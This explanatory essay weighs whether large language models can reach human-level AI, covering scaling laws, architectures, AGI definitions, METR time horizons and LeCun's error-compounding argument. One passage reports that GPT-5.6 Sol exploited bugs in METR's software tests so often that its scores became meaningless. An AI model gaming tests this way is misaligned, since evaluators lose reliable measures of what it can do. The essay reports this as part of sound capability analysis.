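# Are large language models a dead end for human-level AI, and does the extinction-risk argument depend on the answer?

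## What is being claimed: language models, human-level AI and three meanings of "dead end"

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text and that, after further training, can answer questions, write programs and carry out long tasks on a computer. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. The companies behind them say they are working towards human-level AI, but some well-known researchers argue that LLMs will never get there. The most prominent is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who announced in November 2025 that he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist and now has his own company, AMI Labs. In a debate with the Google researcher Adam Brown, reported by The Decoder, he argued that LLMs are a dead end on the way to human-like intelligence. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he still held that view in July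 2026.

The same claim is often used to answer other researchers' warnings that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The argument is that today's systems are only language models and that language models lead nowhere. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun himself has "zero concerns" about extinction. The two questions are therefore whether LLMs can lead to human-level AI and whether the case for worrying about extinction depends on the answer. People who argue about either question often mean different things by "LLM", "human-level" and "dead end".

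### How a language model is made

Software first cuts text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the network turns every token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In most LLMs many of the layers use attention: for each token, the network computes how relevant every earlier token is and blends in information from those tokens in proportion. A network designed around attention is a transformer. At the end of the stack the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary:

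p(next token | earlier tokens)

During training, the penalty for each guess is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if p is 0.5 and 3.00 if p is 0.05. An algorithm then nudges the network's adjustable numbers, called parameters, in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. To generate text, the trained model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a program uses these probabilities to pick one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text.

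Pretraining repeats the guess-and-nudge step on a vast scale. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes in unusual detail how the chip maker trained a model with 550 billion parameters. Pretraining covered 20 trillion tokens, the first 15 trillion chosen for variety and the last 5 trillion for quality. About half of the first portion was filtered or synthetic web text. NVIDIA then tuned the model on curated examples and applied reinforcement learning (RL), a form of trial and error in which behaviour that earns a higher score becomes more likely. The score can come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from a second model that stands in for human judgement. NVIDIA ran RL on reasoning, coding, tool use, safety and conversation. It also trained more than ten specialist models and used them to correct the main model, token by token, on text that the main model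 had produced.

An agent is a system that chooses actions over many steps to bring about an outcome. To make one from an LLM, engineers wrap the model in a program that gives it a goal and a list of tools (a search engine, a file system, a place to run code). The model writes a command, the program executes it and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model writes the next command. The program can also save notes to a file and load them in a later session. The model's parameters usually don't change during this process, so anything the agent "remembers" from earlier sessions is in the notes.

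Engineers can therefore change four layers more or less separately: the *architecture* (the structure of the network), the *training signal* (what the network is scored on), the *data*, and the *surrounding system* of tools, notes and loops. Arguments about dead ends often shift between these layers. LeCun's main objection in the debate with Brown, that predicting discrete tokens cannot work for a continuous physical world, concerns the training signal. His comparison between an LLM's 30 trillion words and the large amount of visual data that reaches a small child concerns the data. Either point could be right even if nothing is wrong with the architecture.

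### "LLM" and "transformer" are different things

Some language models are not transformers. *Mamba* (2023), by Albert Gu and Tri Dao, presented a language model with no attention at all and claimed that it was the first such model to match a strong transformer recipe. Mamba belongs to a family called state-space models. Instead of looking back over every earlier token, it carries forward a running summary of fixed size, h, and updates it as each token x arrives. In the second version, Mamba-2, the update is

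h_t = α_t h_{t−1} + γ_t B_t x_t

where α_t, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast the old summary fades, and γ_t and B_t set how the new token enters. All three depend on the current token. The attraction is cost. Attention's computation grows with the square of the text's length, and the running summary's grows only in proportion. The price is that a fixed-size summary has to leave things out, and some models of this kind could not even track whether a string of bits held an odd or even number of ones.

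*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) repaired much of that weakness and beat a comparable transformer by 2.2 percentage points in average accuracy on language tasks. Its models had 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the paper calls transformers the industry standard. At larger sizes, the usual compromise is a hybrid. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) found that an 8-billion-parameter network with 24 Mamba-2 layers, only 4 attention layers and 28 layers of neither kind matched or exceeded transformers on common language tests. NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter model is also a hybrid.

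Many transformers are not language models, and some of the clearest examples come from LeCun's own programme. Assran, Bardes and colleagues, including LeCun, trained the video model V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025). During training, patches of a video are hidden and the model predicts an abstract description of what is missing. This stage uses no language, yet both of the model's main parts are transformers. The team then trained a robot version, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It is also a transformer, and it predicts the next video frame's description from the earlier frames and the robot's actions, one step at a time, much as an LLM proceeds through a sentence. The later V-JEPA 2.1 keeps the design, and its largest version has 48 transformer blocks, according to *FactorJEPA* (2026).

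| System | Network | What it learns to predict | Data | LLM? | Transformer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical LLM | attention | next token | text | yes | yes |
| Mamba-3 | state-space | next token | text | yes | no |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | both | next token, followed by RL | text | yes | in part |
| V-JEPA 2 | attention | abstract description of hidden video patches | video | no | yes |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | attention | abstract description of the next frame, given an action | robot video | no | yes |

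Although the "A" in JEPA stands for "architecture", LeCun's alternative has the same network structure as the models he criticises. It differs in its training signal and data. His research programme therefore doesn't support the claim that transformers are a dead end, which is different from the claim that LLMs are a dead end.

### What counts as human-level

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), here means AI that matches competent humans at nearly all cognitive work. Published definitions differ considerably in what they require.

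*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the cognitive breadth and skill of a well-educated adult as its standard. It splits a long-established psychological model of human abilities into ten domains worth 10% each, and adapts tests made for people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information from experience and keep it. The paper's authors include Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known people warning about AI risk, so at least some people on different sides of the wider argument accept this standard. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of families of AGI definitions, points out that this definition does not settle whether a system that performs only when prompted would qualify.

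The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* sets a much higher standard. In its 2026 survey, a system counts as AGI only if it is commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

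OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a test of output, and "most" is imprecise. In April 2026 the company's chief executive restated the mission without defining the term, in Altman (2026), *Our principles*. Other definitions are looser. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, describes a 2023 Google DeepMind scheme under which ChatGPT and Gemini already counted as "Emerging AGI". By that standard, language models had already reached a form of AGI, which would settle the dead-end debate.

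A system that does most office jobs better than the people who hold them, but remembers nothing from the day before and relies on notes, would probably meet OpenAI's definition. Hendrycks and colleagues would score it at no more than 90% and say it has a form of amnesia. A system that equals an educated adult in all ten of their domains but costs twenty times a human wage would score 100%. It would still fail the Forecasting Research Institute's test on cost alone, whether or not it could outdo a leading tax lawyer. Someone who predicts that LLMs will take over most office work and someone who predicts that they will never reach human level can therefore both be right.

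Superintelligence is a further step: AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work.

### Three dead-end claims

The *weak* claim is that scaling present methods will not by itself produce human-level AI. Scaling means using more parameters, data or computation while leaving the method largely unchanged. A larger model that reached human level with today's method would refute the claim. The method keeps changing, however, so a fair test requires a written description of what it includes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recall in *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that critics once said LLMs think in a single pass and cannot reason at length. Models now write long chains of thought, which are intermediate text produced before an answer, and then review and extend them. Someone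 who bet against "scaling alone" in 2022 can call this a change of method, but a bet made in 2026 has to treat it as part of the present method.

The *middle* claim is that LLMs need at least one major part that nobody has yet invented. It would be false if an LLM reached human level by combining parts already in the research literature, even if no one had combined them before.

The *strong* claim is that the first human-level AI will not be built on an LLM at all. It would be false if the first system to reach human level had an LLM at its core. A reasonable rule is that a system is built on an LLM if it would lose most of its general ability when engineers removed the network that learned mainly from text. This rule will be harder to apply to hybrids. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026), for example, joins a V-JEPA 2.1 video encoder to a language model through a connecting module, and its ability to interpret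 motion presumably depends on both the encoder and the language model.

The middle claim entails the weak one, since a method that lacks an essential part cannot succeed by getting bigger. Neither entails the strong claim. If someone invents the missing part and adds it to an LLM, the weak and middle claims will have been true and the strong one false. The strong claim does not entail the weak one either, because a rival design might reach human level first even if LLMs would have done so a few years later. People who hold the strong claim usually mean that LLMs cannot reach human level, which is harder to prove.

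Memory provides a plausible hard case. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that long-term memory might take the form of a module that continually adjusts the model's weights to absorb experience, such as a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that engineers can train without changing the original ones. GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025 and memory storage is worth 10 points, so if a laboratory had given it a perfect module, its score would have risen only to 67%, with large gaps left in vision, speed and working memory. The hard case arises if scaling closes those gaps and the module supplies the rest.

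The weak claim would then have been right, because scaling alone was not enough. The strong claim would have been wrong, because an LLM would still do the reading and reasoning and supply most of the knowledge. The middle claim would depend on whether the module required a new invention. It would be right if the module needed a new principle for deciding what to keep and what to overwrite, and wrong if careful engineering and an ordinary adapter such as LoRA, which dates from 2021, were enough. I would expect both camps to say they had been right.

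### The second question

The extinction-risk argument is that AI more capable than humans, with goals that nobody can reliably set or correct, could permanently disempower or kill humanity. The argument does not mention language models. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they meant their book as a warning about superintelligence, not LLMs in particular, and that they discuss LLMs because they are the approach that currently works. The physicist and writer Nielsen (2024) complains in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that when people bring up superintelligence, others respond with something LLMs can't do. He likens this to refuting a claim about rockets with facts about bicycles.

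That reply is good but incomplete, because an argument can depend on an unstated assumption. Perhaps the evidence that goals are hard to set comes only from LLMs, or perhaps another design would be easier to control. Timing also matters. Nielsen grants that many of his concerns lose their urgency for anyone who thinks AGI is many decades away. And the dead-end claim alone does not justify LeCun's own lack of worry. According to The Decoder, he argues that LLMs pose no existential threat at present because they cannot really plan, but he also expects smarter systems to follow. His reassurance about those systems depends on the hard-coded goals and guardrails he wants to build into them.

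## What scaling has delivered, and what could stop it

Engineers can forecast quite accurately how well a larger language model will predict text, but their forecasts of what it will be able to do are much less accurate. Much of the dispute over the weak dead-end claim, that scaling alone won't be enough, comes from that difference.

### The scaling law

The best-known forecasting formula dates from 2022. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted a curve to the results:

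L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average penalty −log p per token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite network, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and α and β set how fast they shrink. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

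The team's own model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D). Its network term is 0.083 and its text term is 0.163, so its loss is 0.247 above the floor E. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so making both N and D ten times larger increases computation a hundredfold. The two terms then fall to 0.038 and 0.086, a total of 0.124, which is half the earlier gap. Halving the gap again takes another hundredfold increase in computation.

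| Computation | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Loss above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.247 |
| 100 times more | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 0.124 |
| 10,000 times more | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10^27 | 0.062 |
| 1,000,000 times more | 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 5.9 × 10^29 | 0.032 |

The lower rows extrapolate far beyond the models used for the fit, and the constants are less certain than they look. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their refit puts the floor at 1.82, and with their constants the same hundredfold increase cuts the gap by slightly more than half, from 0.157 to 0.069. The refit still supports the practical advice to use about 20 tokens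 per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that this advice holds even though different readings of the original models' sizes disagree by as much as 15.2%.

That advice was itself an improvement in method. Chinchilla used the same amount of computation as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on four times as much text. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than 7 points above Gopher. So the main gain in the paper that gave scaling its standard formula came from using the same amount of computation differently.

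### Why lower loss does not say which abilities appear

The hundredfold increase above lowers total loss from 1.94 to 1.81. The model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct next token therefore rises from 14.4% to 16.3%. No one can tell from these percentages whether the larger model can prove theorems.

One reason is that loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on getting a step of algebra right, and the probability a model gives to the correct token in those cases rises from 1% to 99%. The model now almost always gets that step right, but its average loss has fallen by less than 0.0005.

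Another reason is that useful work takes many steps. If a task needs 100 correct steps in a row and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, it finishes 13% of its attempts. At 99.9% per step it finishes 90%. A modest, steady improvement at each step can therefore look like the sudden arrival of a new ability. (Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, so the true relation is less brutal.)

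*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes three phenomena that complicate the smooth curve. Emergent abilities appear abruptly as models grow. In inverse scaling, larger models do worse at a task. In grokking, a network suddenly starts to solve new examples long after it has memorised its training examples. The formula alone therefore gives neither side of the dead-end debate much support, because human-level abilities may not arrive even if the curve stays smooth, and gains in ability may not shrink when improvements in loss do.

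### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and computation while answering

The formula covers only pretraining. Laboratories now scale two other things as well.

More computation lets laboratories train models with reinforcement learning (RL) on more problems, with more and longer attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits RL with the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Laboratories find it harder to use RL on work such as choosing the next research question, where nobody can define success exactly or check for it quickly.

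A laboratory can also use more computation while the model answers, by letting it write a longer chain of thought, try several approaches or work alongside copies of itself. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran used roughly 400 million tokens working with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a single preprint about quantum gravity. That is about one 3,500th of the text Chinchilla trained on. Nobody has verified the physics, and other physicists contest it.

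A company pays for pretraining and RL once per model, but it pays for answering every time somebody asks a question. The three approaches also depend on each other, since RL teaches a model to make good use of a long chain of thought. The weak claim is much easier to defend if it covers only bigger pretraining runs than if it covers any amount of all three.

### Longer tasks and higher scores

The best-known measure of what these efforts have delivered is METR's time horizon. METR gives models tasks that people have also done, and uses the time people took as the measure of difficulty. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which one can write as

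P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time for the task and k sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon is h, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. Asking for 80% reliability gives a much shorter horizon. With k = 1, for example, it would be a quarter as long.

Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's time-horizon estimates as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). By then METR was running out of hard tasks, and its confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the tests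 so often that its estimate ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. METR considered none of those values reliable.

METR responded with a longer and more varied set of tasks, described by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays the main result from The Information: GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That rate is consistent with the older measurements. Going from o1's 40 minutes to Astra's 40 hours is a factor of 60, or about six doublings in the 21 months between their releases, which is one every 3.5 months. However, the human times for the longest new tasks are estimates, so results for those tasks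 are still less certain than results for mid-length ones.

Some critics reject the measure altogether. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the human times come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers and that the tasks are unrealistic. METR also acknowledges that its tasks differ from real work in several ways. A program scores every answer, nobody else is involved, resources are rarely tight, and mistakes are rarely penalized. These objections weaken the inference that a model that can complete week-long test tasks could do a week of somebody's job, but they don't explain the several-hundredfold increase in task length since GPT-4 on the same general kind of task.

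Scores on other measures have also risen. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch has put GPT-4 at about 126, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra at 167. The scale has no mark for human level, so it can show how fast models are improving but not how far they are from human level. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score was about 5% in July 2025 and that Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, after Epoch had corrected the set and cut it from 50 problems to 43.

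Larger training runs explain only part of this. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the findings. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that this use accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting reasoning from the public version. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the change of pace is clear only when unreleased models are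 included, so outsiders can't check it well. If METR is right, "scaling with the method largely unchanged" poorly describes what the laboratories are doing, and nobody is running a pure version of the experiment that the weak claim is about.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

The most striking single result is in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859. It states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, have real part 1/2.

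According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof relies on a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced the technique with a chain of transformations and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He writes that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end and admits that he is not yet expert in the parts it worked out.

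He published about 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and no ordinary paper. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof against basic logical axioms. Kernels written separately in several programming languages guard against a bug in any one kernel. The kernel can't check whether the theorem at the top of the file matches the famous problem, so people have to do that.

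They did so within a day. The Mathlib Initiative, which maintains a library of formal mathematics, and the non-profit that develops Lean certified on 21 November that both the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the checking programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the checks. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's statement matched Mathlib's existing definition of the hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 modules and found that the five main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The theorems also cover a generalised version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not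 the broader conjectures about other L-functions.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, still listed the problem as unsolved in late November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president told the BBC that it hadn't decided what to do, according to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. In IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Fields medallist James Maynard notes that no person yet fully understands the proof. A shorter version may make it easier to understand. VentureBeat reports that Luke Sernau and collaborators have produced one of roughly 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length, which has passed several independent kernel checks.

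Other recent AI results in mathematics vary considerably in how firmly they are established. OpenAI announced in September that its internal model had proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed. Scientific American reported that Lean had certified the proof, amid a dispute over credit with the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate Lean proofs that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, differ. Anthropic acknowledged in its paper that only AI readers had judged whether the formal statements matched the informal claims, which Lean's kernel can't check. The topologist Mohammed Abouzaid complained in Quanta Magazine that a paper by Claude of nearly 100 pages, on the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere, was poorly written.

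The Riemann proof makes it hard to maintain that systems built on LLMs can only repeat or lightly rearrange what people have already worked out. It is much weaker evidence against the weak claim, because a person chose the approach and the proof checker gave exact feedback, which few other subjects offer. Mathematics is also only one of the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues use to define human-level AI. When Elon Musk called the result superintelligence, LeCun replied that we still lack fully autonomous cars, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with 20 hours of practice (NDTV, 2026). That is a fair reply to Musk, but it doesn't show that the systems have stopped improving.

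### Where the gains are smaller

METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports that OpenAI acknowledges a similar gap in its own data.

Epoch AI found much the same in its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch. None of them, including the two that top Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions from two unpublished AI papers. The agents completed all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Two papers are a tiny sample,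 and newer models have appeared since.

AI agents show the same weakness when compared with human researchers on cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget below which an AI agent buys more improvement than a human researcher and above which it buys less. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that each 1% gain in speed takes about $2,500 of human labour. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run. Two older models produced no gain distinguishable from noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

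These results have two possible explanations. One is that judgement improves too, some way behind coding, because skills learned on checkable problems carry over. The other is that RL improves whatever a program can score and leaves the rest nearly where it was, so the time-horizon chart can keep rising without the gains extending to most of what people do at work. Repeating the judgement tests a second and third time, on the same tasks with newer models, would distinguish the two, since a single round can't show whether judgement is improving.

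### Text, power, money and the cost of reinforcement learning

Scaling could also end because somebody runs out of something. The table of halvings above helps to show where.

The first possible limit is the supply of text. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected laboratories to use it up between 2026 and 2032. That stock probably covers the 140 trillion tokens needed in the third row of the table, but not the 1,400 trillion needed in the fourth. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that repeated text stays almost as useful as new text for about four passes, so repetition might stretch the supply to the equivalent of 1,200 trillion tokens. Companies also generate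 synthetic text, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3 Ultra. This works best where errors can be filtered out, which again favours code and mathematics.

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is still the most careful public estimate for electricity. It estimated that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations would be feasible by the end of the decade, with power and chip production as the tightest limits and single sites drawing 1 to 5 gigawatts. That number of operations is more than thirty times the figure in the third row and about a third of the figure in the fourth. Construction is roughly on this path. In September 2026, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts.

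Money may become the limit sooner. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that costs were growing 2.4-fold a year and projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. At constant prices, a run a hundred times larger than a $1 billion run would cost $100 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion between them on capital projects in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, so one such increase is imaginable for a company that expects to earn the money back, but a second, to $10 trillion, is not. Cheaper chips and better methods will lower these costs, but most further scaling would have to come from them rather than from higher spending.

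Reinforcement learning (RL) is also expensive to scale. In pretraining, the model receives a correction for every token. In RL it may write 100,000 tokens and receive a single pass or fail at the end, which carries at most one bit of information. Longer tasks make this worse, because each attempt takes more computation and the score arrives later. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord compared charts that OpenAI had published for its early reasoning models and estimated that using 10,000 times more computation for RL improves performance about as much as using 100 times more computation while answering. If that ratio still holds, the gains since late 2024 were rapid partly because RL spending started very low, and they'll be expensive to repeat. Two years of changes in method may have altered the ratio, but the laboratories don't publish enough for outsiders to tell.

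METR looked for such obstacles at Anthropic and saw no evidence of significant ones that would prevent further progress, though Anthropic redacted the analysis. None of these limits concerns what an LLM could learn with unlimited resources. If the money runs out before LLMs reach human level, the weak claim will be true for economic reasons, but the strong claim may still be false.

### Earlier announcements of a limit

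People have announced the end of this kind of progress several times. In March 2022, Gary Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* argued that scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, that they measured prediction and not comprehension, and that progress would require combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Models have kept improving since then. The model behind ChatGPT, which arrived eight months later, had a time horizon of 30 seconds, compared with a working week now. But Marcus was right that loss is a poor guide to understanding and that companies would need more than larger networks. The Riemann proof came from a neural network working with a symbolic proof checker, which is closer to the hybrid he recommended than he or his opponents tend to say.

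Reports in late 2024 made narrower and better claims. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. These claims hold up fairly well for pretraining, and OpenAI's later models relied heavily on reinforcement learning and long chains of thought. Many readers mistakenly took them as claims about AI in general. OpenAI released o1 in full in December 2024, and in under two years its successors had a time horizon about 60 times as long.

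Doubts about further progress returned after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, which disappointed many users, partly because OpenAI had promised so much. Cal Newport asked in The New Yorker, *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* But GPT-5's 3-hour time horizon was on the existing trend, and Claude Opus 4.6 had quadrupled it within six months.

A smaller case is the hardest to score. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (May 2025), Marcus mocked a forecast that within 12 months AI would do "a reasonable job" on most of the messiest cognitive tasks longer than an hour. A year later, the best models had time horizons well beyond an hour on tidy, checkable tasks, so the trend he distrusted had continued. But the forecast was about messy tasks, and tests at METR and Epoch suggest he may have been right about those.

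## Whether predicting the next word has a built-in ceiling

Some critics argue that a system that learns to predict human text and then writes one token at a time will fall short of human-level AI however large it gets. Shortages of text, power or money might also stop language models from improving, but cheaper chips or a larger budget would raise those limits. The arguments for a ceiling built into the method start from different premises, and several are about a model that answers at once and never checks its work.

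### Compounding errors

LeCun's best-known argument fits on one slide. Suppose every token has a probability e of taking the answer out of the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each token has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong, and errors are independent, the chance that a 1,000-token answer is correct is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. LeCun (2024) concluded in *Objective-Driven AI* that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

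If the model makes just as many errors as before but the system finds and repairs 99% of them before finishing, only one token in 10,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and the chance of a correct 1,000-token answer is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun calls the independence of errors "a very strong assumption", and PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* shows that his 2025 slides stated this assumption next to the formula. But the argument depends on errors being permanent, not on their being independent. If every token brings at least a 1% risk of a fatal error, whatever came before it, the chance of success falls at least as fast as 0.99^n even when errors cluster. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests an alternative in which each token can derail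 an answer with probability e or bring a derailed answer back on track with probability r. In the long run, such an answer is on track r/(r + e) of the time. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, that is 91%, however long the answer gets. Miranda proposes testing the two models against real systems but reports no results.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a formal version of LeCun's argument, treats errors as permanent by definition. It compares the output with a reference text of the same length and assumes that adding more text never brings the two closer. That assumption suits copying out a document but not writing a proof or a program, where a wrong line does no harm if a correction follows.

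Whether models recover from their mistakes depends on how they were trained. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number attached to each and asked them to keep a running total as the words came in. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers then planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. Models that answered directly made more mistakes when they saw more past mistakes, and making the models larger didn't help. This is worse than LeCun's formula assumes, because the formula keeps e constant. But models trained with RL to write out their reasoning were unaffected, even when every earlier total in the record was wrong.

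The forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes a commenter who argues that a model trained only on human text has no examples of the kind of mistakes it makes. If it writes that the queen was captured when it wasn't, it carries on as if that were true, because chess books don't contain such errors. To learn to recover, it would need a vast collection of its own mistakes with corrections, which the commenter thought would probably never exist. According to *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022), the total error from imitation alone grows at least in proportion to the length of the text and at most with its square. Laboratories have since found ways to produce the data needed to learn from these mistakes. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts, and NVIDIA used specialist models to correct Nemotron 3 Ultra on text it had generated.

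Engineers can also add error correction from outside. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks it takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. The team asked for each move separately and kept sampling answers until one was k votes ahead. If a single answer is right with probability p and all the wrong answers agree, which is the worst case, the vote is right with probability

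p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the vote fails about once in 96 million moves, so the chance of finishing the puzzle is 99%. The team reported a run of more than a million steps without an error. But people had already split the task into single moves, and voting works only if the right answer is the most common one.

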